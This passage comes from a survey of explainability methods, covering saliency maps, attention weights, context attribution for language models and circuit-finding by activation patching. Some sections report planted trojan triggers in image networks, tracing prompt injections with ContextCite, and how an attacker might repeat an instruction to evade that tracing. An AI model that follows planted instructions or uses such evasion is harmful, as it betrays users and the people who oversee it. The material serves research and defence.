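People firmly rejected the models that named the wrong breeds, but most gave the predicted labels as their reason, not the maps. They may have relied on the labels because they already knew something about dogs, which would not be true of an unfamiliar task. The spurious background tested the maps more directly. Most participants noticed that the maps didn't mark the part of the picture they expected, and ratings fell with two of the three methods. With the third, integrated gradients, the median rating was the same as for the normal model, and some people still recommended the model with the spurious background.

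### Looking for an artefact nobody has described

In the 2020 experiment, every picture contained the spurious feature. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) considered a harder case, in which an engineer doesn't know that a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays relies on a hospital's tag. If none of the X-rays she inspects has a tag, no map can highlight it. She would have to notice something odd in the maps of X-rays without one.

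They used X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. They added an artefact (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of a single class. To check whether a network relied on the artefact, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as flawed if it then assigned more than 85% of these images to the artefact's class, and as clean if it assigned fewer than 10%.

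For networks that estimated a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, with the tag as the artefact, the SSIM between maps was:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed network on tagged images, against a map marking only the tag (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Flawed network against clean network, on untagged images (lower is better) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
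| Clean network on tagged images, against a map marking only the tag (lower is better) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

People could use the methods to confirm a suspicion about the tag (top row), but the maps also marked the tag when the network did not use it (bottom row), which weakens that result. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps of the clean network resembled the tag-only map slightly more (0.76) than those of the flawed network (0.71). A likely cause is that a tag has sharp edges, and several methods mark edges even in an untrained network. Someone who suspects a tag and sees it highlighted therefore still has to remove it and check whether the prediction changes.

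The middle row is harder to interpret. Three of the methods have low similarities, 0.35 to 0.39, so the two networks' maps did differ. But an engineer has only one network, and the maps from two clean networks might also differ. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps gave no reliable sign of an artefact the user didn't know about. With the blurred background, the methods worked poorly even when the user knew about the artefact.

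They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Some participants learned which artefacts to look for and the rest did not. Each group saw SmoothGrad maps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the predictions. One of the others, TCAV, measures how strongly a prediction responds to a concept that the user defines. The second lists the training examples that most influenced the prediction. The median willingness to recommend the flawed model, again from 1 to 5, was:

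| Explanation | Not told about artefacts | Told about artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |

SmoothGrad lowered the median rating by a point, from "probably" to undecided, whether or not people knew what to look for. Only people who knew about the artefacts and used TCAV rejected the flawed model. Adebayo and colleagues advised anyone using attributions to find such flaws to start from a specific suspicion, choose images that contain the suspected artefact, and explain the score of the class the artefact is supposed to indicate.

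Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps contain more information than people can see. They also criticized SSIM as a measure of that information. In an artificial example with simple shapes, pure noise scored 0.965 on SSIM for marking a known artefact, while a perfect method scored 1.000.

Their alternative replaces the human observer with a trained classifier:

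1. Train 100 networks on images with an artefact in one class and 100 on clean images.
2. Make explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and train a classifier to tell from one explanation whether the network behind it was flawed.
3. Test the classifier on explanations from the remaining 60 networks.

The result is the classifier's accuracy, and 0.5 means that the explanations contain no usable information. With a small square, a stripe or random noise as the artefact, the accuracy for integrated gradients was 0.72 to 0.83 on one set of simple shapes and 0.99 to 1.00 on another. On the second set, the classifier did almost as well on images that neither contained the artefact nor belonged to the class the artefact indicates, although a person would see nothing unusual in the heatmaps for those images.

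This agrees with the aeroplane case, where clustering found a pattern that people had overlooked, but it is only a partial answer. The classifier learned from networks that researchers had deliberately given the same artefact, so building such a classifier requires knowing what to look for. Cardozo and colleagues did not test it on a type of artefact missing from its training, and it is unclear how much of its accuracy would remain on real photographs.

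### Can the methods locate a planted trigger?

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted trojans, hidden rules that make a network give a particular wrong answer whenever a trigger appears. For example, a smiley emoji anywhere in a photograph made their network answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. To create the rules, they pasted a patch into one of every 3,000 training images and changed the label. The network's accuracy on normal images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

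Casper and colleagues gave 16 attribution methods from a standard software library the unusually easy task of marking the trigger patch in photographs that already contained it. They measured the correlation between each map and the patch's true position, for two networks and 100 photographs. Occlusion was the only method that consistently beat an edge detector. The plain gradient, LIME, sampled Shapley values and two other removal methods did slightly better than the edge detector on average.

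An earlier scoring of the same experiment used the average per-pixel difference between the map and a mask with 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. By that measure, most methods usually scored better than the edge detector, but all except occlusion nearly always scored worse than a map of all zeros.

A blank map has a low average error because the trigger is small. A patch of 64 by 64 pixels covers about 8% of a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, so the blank map's error is only 0.08. A map that gave every pixel of the patch a score of 0.5 and every other pixel 0.1 would show the trigger clearly, and its correlation with the mask would be 1. But its average error would be 0.13, which is worse than the blank map's.

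Casper acknowledged that a map can alert a person to a trigger without covering it exactly. But a map that marked only a single pixel of the trigger would score better than the blank one. Most of the methods therefore assign a good deal of importance to irrelevant parts of the picture, even though a network with a trojan relies unusually strongly on its trigger.

Occlusion may have done well because a sliding square suits a compact patch. Casper and colleagues warned that it has trouble with very small features, very large ones, and combinations of several. They also considered the task artificial, since someone who already has images that trigger the bug could study how the network handles them without any attribution. For finding an unknown trigger, they preferred methods that generate images from scratch to make the network give a chosen wrong answer. These methods need no example of the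 trigger and achieved more with less information, though they also often failed.

### Heatmaps in medicine

Many medical researchers have tested whether heatmaps mark the disease. In 2021, Arun and colleagues tested eight methods on X-rays showing pneumonia or collapsed lungs. They checked whether the maps located the abnormality, changed when the network's weights were randomized, and stayed similar across repeated training runs and different network designs. Every method failed at least one test, and networks trained to locate the abnormality did so better than the maps.

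Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven methods with radiologists at locating ten common findings. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but all seven were less accurate than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes, as one would expect from Grad-CAM's coarse grid, where a single cell can be larger than a small nodule. The heatmaps were also less accurate when the network was less confident, which is when a doctor might want them most.

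Attribution is even harder on three-dimensional scans. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist who didn't know which method had produced each map rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from a network that reads whole scans. Of these, 37 marked the slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core.

As in other localisation tests, a map that misses a tumour may be wrong, or it may correctly show that the network used something else, as the COVID-19 detectors did. Either way, a doctor can't use the map to find the lesion. It could still warn the doctor, but only if they recognise a strange map as a sign that the prediction is unreliable.

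Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 randomized study of 457 American hospital clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They also saw AI predictions, some from a model that was deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians were also shown heatmaps, which for the biased model marked areas irrelevant to the diagnosis.

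| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, a difference too small to rule out chance. Like the uninformed participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study, the clinicians had not been told how the model was biased. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a systematic review, recommends treating heatmaps as decision support and not as proof that a model is safe. It also notes that studies of clinicians' trust are still scarce compared with studies of explanation methods.

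### Can people predict a model better with attributions?

A more general test than finding bugs is whether people who have seen explanations can predict what the model will do. In 2020, Hase and Bansal ran two versions of this test on models that classified film reviews and tables of personal data. In one, participants studied explained examples and then predicted the model's answers for new cases without explanations. In the other, they saw one case with the model's prediction and an explanation, then predicted its answer to an altered version of the case. Test cases should come without explanations because a list of positive words can give away the answer without teaching anyone how the model works.

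Of the five kinds of explanation tested, LIME clearly helped only with the tables, and a method based on similar examples helped with the altered cases. People's ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict whether it had helped them, which is a reason to distrust studies that only ask users for their opinion.

Results for images are mixed. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues in which LRP maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but were of limited use for predicting its answers on new images. In another 2020 study, Shen and Huang showed people misclassified photographs and asked them to guess the wrong label the model had chosen. People who saw saliency maps guessed less accurately than those who did not.

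Nguyen and colleagues gave users a more practical task in 2021. They showed 320 members of the public and 11 experts photographs with the model's labels and asked whether each label was correct. Attribution maps were no more effective than showing the most similar training photographs. When the labels were dog breeds, people who used the maps did worse than the model alone.

Colin and colleagues (2022) tested 1,150 people on three tasks and found that attribution maps helped on two of them. The maps helped people predict a classifier of wolves and huskies that relied on the background, as in the experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues. They also helped with a classifier of leaves, where the useful cue was unfamiliar to most participants. On ImageNet photographs that the model often confused, no method helped more than having no explanation. The usual faithfulness scores poorly predicted which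 methods helped people.

A heatmap can show which region of an image a model uses, and that was most of what people needed to know in the wolf and leaf examples. But if a model confuses two species of fox and both heatmaps mark the animal's head, the user still doesn't know whether the mistake came from the colour of the fur, the size of the ears or something else. To find out, they would have to guess a cause and change it in the photograph, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the tag.

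## Which parts of a prompt does a language model's answer depend on?

For several years, many researchers used a network's attention weights to score the words in a text. The network already computes these weights, and they look like attributions because they are never negative and add up to 1.

### The argument over attention weights

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this habit on a model design that was common at the time. In this design, a recurrent network reads a text in both directions and produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each word. An attention layer gives each hidden state a weight and takes the weighted average. A final layer turns the average into a prediction.

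Very different weights can lead to the same average. Suppose that the final layer gives the hidden states of three words in a film review these scores, where negative means "bad review":

| Word | Score | Learned weight | Alternative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| waste | −5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| was | −4.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| movie | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | −4.5 | −4.5 |

With either set of weights, the model gives the review a 1% probability of being positive. The first set suggests that "waste" determined the prediction, and the second suggests that "was" did. Even a word with as little meaning as "was" can have a strongly negative score, because its hidden state also carries information about the words around it.

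For each text, Jain and Wallace searched for attention weights that were as different as possible from the ones the trained network had learned but changed its output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They often found weights that were almost completely different. In many cases, randomly shuffling the learned weights also had little effect on the output.

They then compared attention with the gradient and with leave-one-out scores, which measure the change in output when one word is missing. Their measure was Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 if they agree on only half the pairs. Some of the averages were:

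| Texts | Attention and gradient | Attention and leave-one-out | Attention and gradient, words processed separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, negative | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Baseball posts (against hockey) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The last column comes from a simpler network that processes each word separately. Attention agrees with the gradient much better there, probably because each hidden state describes only its own word. Jain and Wallace did not treat the gradient or leave-one-out scores as the truth, but these two generally agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either. Hospital records of patients with diabetes were an exception, in that moving attention off a few words that probably indicated the diagnosis changed the prediction.

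Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the search for alternative weights. A trained part of the network computes the weights, but Jain and Wallace had overwritten them separately for each text, which doesn't show that any network would produce the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained new networks to copy the original network's predictions while making their attention as different from the original's as possible. This worked to some extent on all four data sets they tried, but for the same change in output, the weights could not move nearly as far as in Jain and Wallace's search.

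They also proposed simpler checks. One was to fix all the weights at the same value. On news articles this lowered the F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the network hardly needed attention and its weights could explain little. On the diabetes records the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Another check was to give the weights to a network that processes words separately:

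| Source of the weights | F1, diabetes | F1, film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to have different attention | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the original weights than with weights it learned itself, so the original weights contain information about which words are useful. On the film reviews, it did worse with the alternative weights than with equal weights, although the network that produced the alternative weights predicted as well as the original network.

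The two sides ended up fairly close. Wiegreffe and Pinter thought attention weights could still give people a plausible explanation. But they confirmed that different attention weights can accompany the same predictions in some tasks, and warned researchers against treating the weights as the one faithful explanation. Neither paper supports the view that attention weights are meaningless. Whether they are informative depends on the model and the task, so researchers have to check each case.

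### From one attention layer to a thousand heads

Those experiments used one attention layer, but a transformer such as Llama-3.1-8B has more than a thousand attention heads spread over many layers, each head with its own weights. Averaging the weights over all the heads ignores that information moves through the layers in stages.

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, traces attention back through the layers to the input tokens. It averages the attention heads within each layer and multiplies the resulting tables of weights across layers. Suppose the position where the model writes its answer takes half its information from "it" in the second layer, and "it" took 0.6 of its information from "dog" in the first. "Dog" then receives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 through that route. A transformer also adds each token's previous vector to the result of attention, so before multiplying,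 rollout averages each layer's table with one in which each token attends only to itself. The method accounts only for how much attention each token receives, not for what the token's vector contains or what the other parts of the network do with it.

Relevance propagation can handle transformers, but it needs additional rules where they multiply activations together. For a product a × b, gradient times input gives each factor the full value of ab, so the attributions add up to 2ab. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, gives each factor half. It also has rules for softmax and the normalisation layers, and it traces the relevance of an output token back to the prompt in one backward pass.

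### Removing sentences at random

People often give a language model documents along with a question, and want to know which documents led to a statement in the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) named this task context attribution and distinguished it from finding text that supports the statement. For example, a sentence that the model misreads can cause a false statement without supporting it.

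ContextCite applies the idea behind LIME to generated text. It works as follows:

1. Divide the documents into sources, usually sentences.
2. Make 32 or more copies of the prompt, leaving out each source with probability 1/2.
3. For each copy, calculate the probability p that the model would write its original response, without generating a new one.
4. Convert p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). A straight-line fit can predict probabilities above 1 or below 0, while log-odds have no limits.
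5. Fit a linear function with Lasso, as LIME does. The weight of each source is its score.

For example, suppose that two sentences matter. The log-odds of the response are 3 with both, 0 without the first, 1 without the second and −2 without either. Removing the first sentence lowers the log-odds by 3, removing the second lowers them by 2, and removing both lowers them by 5, so scores of 3 and 2 describe the model exactly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found nearly this pattern in an answer about the weather in Antarctica, where two of the 98 sentences accounted for most of the response.

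Thirty-two runs can be enough for 98 sentences because only a few of the sentences affect the response. If k of the d sentences affect it, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to k × log(d), so going from 100 sentences to 10,000 only doubles the number of runs if k stays the same. The same runs can also be used to attribute any other statement in the response.

ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat averaged attention, gradients and leave-one-out scores on questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that combine several documents, and news summaries. Averaged attention came close to ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini. Attention rollout was less effective than averaged attention.

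The linear fit can fail when several sources state the same fact, because the response changes only if all of them are missing. Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", deleting the second sentence makes "he" refer to John. Scoring single words is less accurate than scoring sentences, perhaps because words depend on one another more. Cohen-Wang and colleagues advise users to leave a few altered prompts out of the fit and check how well the scores predict the model's behavior on them.

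### Cheaper estimates

Thirty-two runs per response is a lot for a busy service. Leave-one-out scoring needs one run per source, which is even more for a long document. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, made it cheaper with three shortcuts:

- **Caching:** A transformer's calculations for a token depend only on the tokens before it. When the tenth sentence is missing, the results for the first nine can be reused. In theory this halves the work, and in practice it made scoring 1.6 times as fast.
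- **Paragraphs first:** With ten paragraphs of ten sentences, scoring every sentence takes 100 runs. Removing whole paragraphs takes ten, and scoring the sentences of the best two takes 20 more on a much shorter text. A paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.
- **A smaller model:** The scores of Llama models with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters had correlations of 0.94 and 0.88 with those of the 70-billion-parameter model that wrote the response.

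Together, the shortcuts made scoring more than 300 times as fast, so it ran about 30 times as fast as generating the response. The scores were still closer to the large model's leave-one-out scores than earlier methods' scores were. But a small model's scores are only indirect evidence about the large model. Like leave-one-out itself, a fast approximation also fails to credit a fact that appears twice.

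Attention weights can also be a shortcut once someone has worked out which heads to trust. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) asked Phi-3.5-mini for the length of a football player's shortest field goal. One head attended to the distances of that player's three kicks, while others attended to unrelated words. Their method, AT2, learns one coefficient per head and scores each part of the prompt by the weighted sum of the attention it receives. It learns the coefficients by predicting the effect of removing random parts of the prompt, using 2,000 examples with 32 altered prompts each.

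That training takes about 64,000 runs, as many as ContextCite would use on 2,000 responses. Afterwards, scoring a response takes less than half as long as a single run. AT2 performed about as well as fitting a new linear function with many runs for each response, even for a model where averaged attention did badly. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself. Attention weights therefore contain the information people hoped to read from them, but extracting it required first measuring the effects of removing parts of the prompt.

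Gradient methods need no training and only one backward pass for each generated token. They usually explain the score of the token the model chose, which is a poor guide when several continuations are about equally good. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, describe three scores, each of which measures how strongly a small change in an input token could affect one property of the output:

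- **Semantic Scope** uses the score of one chosen token. In an example with Llama-3.2, it traced a prediction that someone was "liberal" to "Columbia" and a prediction of "conservative" to "the South".
- **Fisher Scope** uses the whole distribution over possible next tokens. It follows the direction in the network's last hidden state along which a small change alters the distribution most.
- **Temperature Scope** uses the model's confidence, meaning how sharply the distribution peaks.

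When Llama-3.2 translated Dante, Fisher Scope traced "world" to the Italian "mondo" and a more freely translated passage to several source words. Across six models and two benchmarks, Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope significantly outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of the 12 combinations. All three scores measure sensitivity, so they can miss an important source when its effect is saturated. They also have no sign, so they don't show whether a token made the prediction more or less likely.

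Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, developed a way to estimate, with a guarantee, the effect of removing a source completely. They give each source a variable that runs from 0 (present) to 1 (hidden from all attention heads) and write the log-probability of the response as a Taylor series in these variables. Backpropagation gives the first-order terms for all sources exactly. The algorithm estimates the higher-order terms by differentiating along random combinations of the variables, and runs the model directly for the few sources whose estimates are least certain.

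The guarantee assumes that the higher-order terms shrink quickly, a property called stability. With stability, there is a 99% probability that the error for every source is at most proportional to a chosen ε, and the number of evaluations is proportional to √log(1/ε)/ε. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 14 times as many evaluations, but a longer prompt doesn't increase the number. Liaw and colleagues proved that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Each evaluation takes longer than an ordinary run of the model because it also computes higher derivatives.

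Their only experiment was small. They gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct twelve paragraphs, one of which contained the answer to a question. They scored that paragraph exactly, and the higher-order terms for the other eleven shrank over the four orders they measured, as the assumption requires. With so few paragraphs, removing each one in turn may be faster than their method. It is still unknown whether much larger models with long prompts are stable in this sense.

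### How accurate are the scores?

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared four methods. Besides ContextCite and AttriBoT, they used TracLLM, which searches long prompts with leave-one-out scores, and TokenShapley, which estimates Shapley values for single tokens. One measure was the linear datamodeling score, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing random sets of sources. For Llama 3 8B the results were:

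| Method | Wikipedia questions (TyDi QA) | Multi-document questions (HotpotQA) | News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| AttriBoT | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| TracLLM | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| TokenShapley | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

This measure favours ContextCite, which fits its scores to the effects of random removals. A test that removes only the top-ranked source favours leave-one-out methods, and AttriBoT usually did best on this test with the two Qwen models. Trinh and colleagues also checked whether a model still answered questions correctly with only the top-ranked passages, and whether it failed without them. By that measure, TracLLM did best in seven of nine settings. As with images, the ranking of methods depends on how the test alters the input.

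### When later sentences depend on earlier ones

A model writes its response one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and on everything written so far. ContextCite therefore holds the earlier part of the response fixed when it scores a statement. Suppose a model reads that a man was born in 1990 and writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." ContextCite may find no source in the prompt for the second sentence, because the first already supplies the year. This is a serious limitation for models that write pages of reasoning before they answer.

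One partial solution is to score the reasoning as well. AT2 did this for a DeepSeek reasoning model, treating the sentences of the model's reasoning as sources for the final answer. This shows which steps the answer depended on, but not which parts of the prompt those steps came from.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) introduces a framework called CAGE. For each generated sentence or token, CAGE uses any attribution method to score the influence of the prompt and all earlier output. It replaces negative scores with zero and scales the rest to add up to 1. The scores form a graph in which each sentence or token can be influenced only by the text before it.

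For example, suppose that the prompt gives the man's year of birth and today's date, and the direct shares are:

| Generated sentence | Year of birth (prompt) | Today's date (prompt) | "He was born in 1990" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He was born in 1990" | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| "He is 34 years old" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Counting only direct influence, today's date matters three times as much to the second sentence as the year of birth. CAGE also passes on the 0.6 that came through the first sentence. The year of birth then gets 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64, and today's date gets 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36. For a longer response, if the matrix A holds all the direct shares, the total influence is:

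A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

Each further power of A adds the routes that pass through one more generated sentence.

CAGE improved the faithfulness of existing methods by up to 40% on average, and by 134% in the best case, on multi-step reasoning tasks with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. Walker and Ewetz present it as a simplified picture of how influence spreads through the text, not as a description of the network's internal calculations. They drop negative scores because passing these along the graph makes the totals unstable. As a result, a sentence that made the answer less likely looks irrelevant.

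### When the model already had the answer

A source can fully support a statement and still get a score near zero if the model learned the same fact in training and would have written the statement without the source. A low score can therefore mean that the source is irrelevant or redundant.

Trinh and colleagues tested this by controlling what a model had learned. They collected 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity and paired each with six passages. They fine-tuned the model on the documents that three of the passages came from and held out the documents that the other three came from. They then compared each method's ranking of the passages before and after fine-tuning.

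Agreement between the two rankings ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. Two random orderings of six passages would average about 0.33, so some of the methods did hardly better than chance. The scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM depend on the probability of the response, and they generally fell after fine-tuning. TokenShapley uses the model's hidden states instead, and its scores changed only slightly.

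Trinh and colleagues also adapted the four methods to label each passage as new to the model or already learned. For two of the methods, the rule compared each passage's score with a run that had no passages. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

They argue that a faithful method should keep giving credit to a passage that supports the answer, whatever the model has learned. ContextCite was designed to meet a different standard. If removing a passage doesn't change the response, a low score correctly shows that the response didn't depend on it, but that score is wrong for a reader who wants to know which document supports the claim. Running the model once without the documents at least shows whether the response needed them.

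### Checking citations and finding planted instructions

Many chatbots cite sources, but the model generates these citations as text, and they may not match the sources it used. To check a statement without relying on such citations, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took the sources that ContextCite scored highest and asked the same model whether the statement followed from them. On 1,000 questions from each of two data sets, this separated correct from incorrect answers much better than asking the model to check against all the documents.

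Regenerating the answer from only the top-ranked sources also improved accuracy, even though those sources had already influenced the original answer most. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a model sometimes identifies the right passage but misinterprets it because the prompt also contains irrelevant text.

SelfCite, which Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a model to cite better by removing parts of the prompt. A citation gets a high reward if the statement becomes less likely without the cited sentences and stays likely when only those sentences remain. The training requires no human-labeled citations. Trinh and colleagues warn that such rewards are unreliable when the model could already answer without the source, because removing the cited sentences then makes little difference, so a correct citation gets little reward.

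Context attribution can also help trace a prompt injection, an instruction that someone has hidden in a document to take control of the response. If the attack works, the planted sentence should have a high score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on three kinds of successful attack:

| Attack | Model | Planted text ranked first | Planted text in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | Phi-3-mini | 90% | 100% |
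| Optimised by a program for each document | Phi-3-mini | 85% | 85% |
| One optimised wrapper for any instruction | Llama-3-8B | 98.9% | 100% |

The first two rows are based on only about 20 cases each. ContextCite was less reliable when the attack changed the response only slightly. In one case, an instruction to mention 10-ball added a false detail to an otherwise normal answer about a pool player, and ContextCite did not rank that instruction first.

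A high score shows that a sentence influenced the answer, but not whether it is malicious, so someone still has to read the highlighted sentences. When Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town, ContextCite traced the refusal to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. The model refused even without the planted text, so the attribution was reasonable, but the sentence was not an attack.

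The tests also did not include an attacker who tried to avoid detection. Such an attacker might repeat the instruction in several places. With five copies, only one in 32 random prompts would leave out all of them, so the linear fit would be based on little evidence that any copy mattered.

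## How are attributions computed for the components inside a model?

Each layer of a neural network takes the output of earlier layers as its input, so the methods that score words and pixels can also score the network's own components, such as neurons, attention heads, whole layers or SAE features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and each direction is an SAE feature. The usual aim of scoring components is to find a circuit, the small set of components and connections that produces a particular behaviour.

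### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces one component's activation with its value on another prompt and measures the change in the output. In an example from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the prompts are "The teacher" and "The teachers", and the output m is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on "The teacher" and record m.
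2. Run it on "The teachers" and save every activation.
3. Run it on "The teacher" again, overwrite one component's activation with the saved value, let the later layers recompute, and record the change in m.

A large change means that the component carries information about whether the noun is singular or plural. A component that only detects that a verb should come next has the same activation on both prompts, so it scores 0. The second prompt therefore acts as the baseline. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, that the choice of second prompt largely defines the task under study.

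Setting a component's activation to zero might give it a value it would never otherwise have. Taking the replacement from a real prompt avoids this, but combining one activation from "The teachers" with all the others from "The teacher" can still produce a mixture unlike anything the model normally computes.

Patching also works in the other direction, by starting from the second prompt and restoring one component's original activation. The two directions can give different results. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, overwriting one changes nothing, but restoring one brings the answer back. If the answer needs both, overwriting one removes it, but restoring one doesn't bring it back. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) found many variants of the technique in use and little consensus on how to choose among them.

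The main obstacle is the amount of computation, because every component needs its own run of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla for one 1,024-token prompt.

### One backward pass for every component

Attribution patching estimates all these changes at once. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, described it as a linear approximation to activation patching. If a is a component's activation on the original prompt and a′ its activation on the other, then:

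change in m ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

This is gradient times input with the second prompt as the baseline. The sign is reversed because patching moves the component towards the baseline. One forward pass on each prompt gives a and a′ for every component, and one backward pass gives the gradients, so three passes replace the billions needed to patch each component separately.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the formula to edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a later component. An edge's score is the change in the earlier component's output multiplied by the gradient at the later component's input, and the highest-scoring edges form the circuit. They tested this on three tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out. One was indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model completes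 "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Attribution patching recovered the known circuit better than ACDC, a search based on exact patching, on two of the three tasks.

The individual estimates were much less accurate. On a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects and tended to be about twice their size. For the worst outliers, the output changed quickly at first as the activation moved towards its other value, then more slowly, so extending the initial slope overestimated the effect.

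Poor estimates can still recover a circuit because this requires only a rough ranking of the edges. On the IOI task, only six edges outside the known circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. Syed and colleagues cautioned that the circuits people had found by hand were imperfect. They got better results by using attribution patching to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

### Why important components get missed

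Kramár and colleagues likewise use attribution patching as a filter and then measure the top-ranked components exactly. The exact measurements reveal any component that scored too high. A component that wrongly scores near zero is a worse problem because it is never measured. They found two common causes of these false negatives.

Gradient estimates can fail when attention heads saturate. A head compares vectors called queries and keys, and the softmax formula turns the comparisons into weights that set how much attention each token gets. If one token already receives nearly all the attention, a tiny change in its key has almost no effect, although swapping in the key from another prompt might move the attention elsewhere. One remedy is to recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all the keys and queries takes less computation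 than two extra forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, for a true effect of 0.1. If the linear estimate of the indirect effect is −1, the component scores 0. Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 1, so the component's average score is above 0.

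In tests on Pythia language models with up to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching beat every other fast approximation, and the two remedies improved it further. The method can still miss important components even with these remedies, so Kramár and colleagues also patch random groups of the unmeasured components together. This gives a statistical upper limit on the largest effect they could have overlooked.

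### Integrated gradients between two prompts

Integrated gradients handles saturation inside a network the same way it does for pixels. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced a version for edges, EAP-IG, which blends the two prompts' inputs in several proportions, runs the model on each blend and averages each edge's gradients across the blends. Each backward pass gives the gradients for all edges, so five blends need five backward passes, however many edges there are.

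Researchers often measure the effect of a patch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's new predictions and its original ones. Plain attribution patching fails with this measure because the divergence before any patch is 0, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is 0 and every component scores 0. EAP-IG works because the gradient is not 0 on the blended inputs. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), a paper on editing the knowledge in language models, used EAP-IG to find which connections to target.

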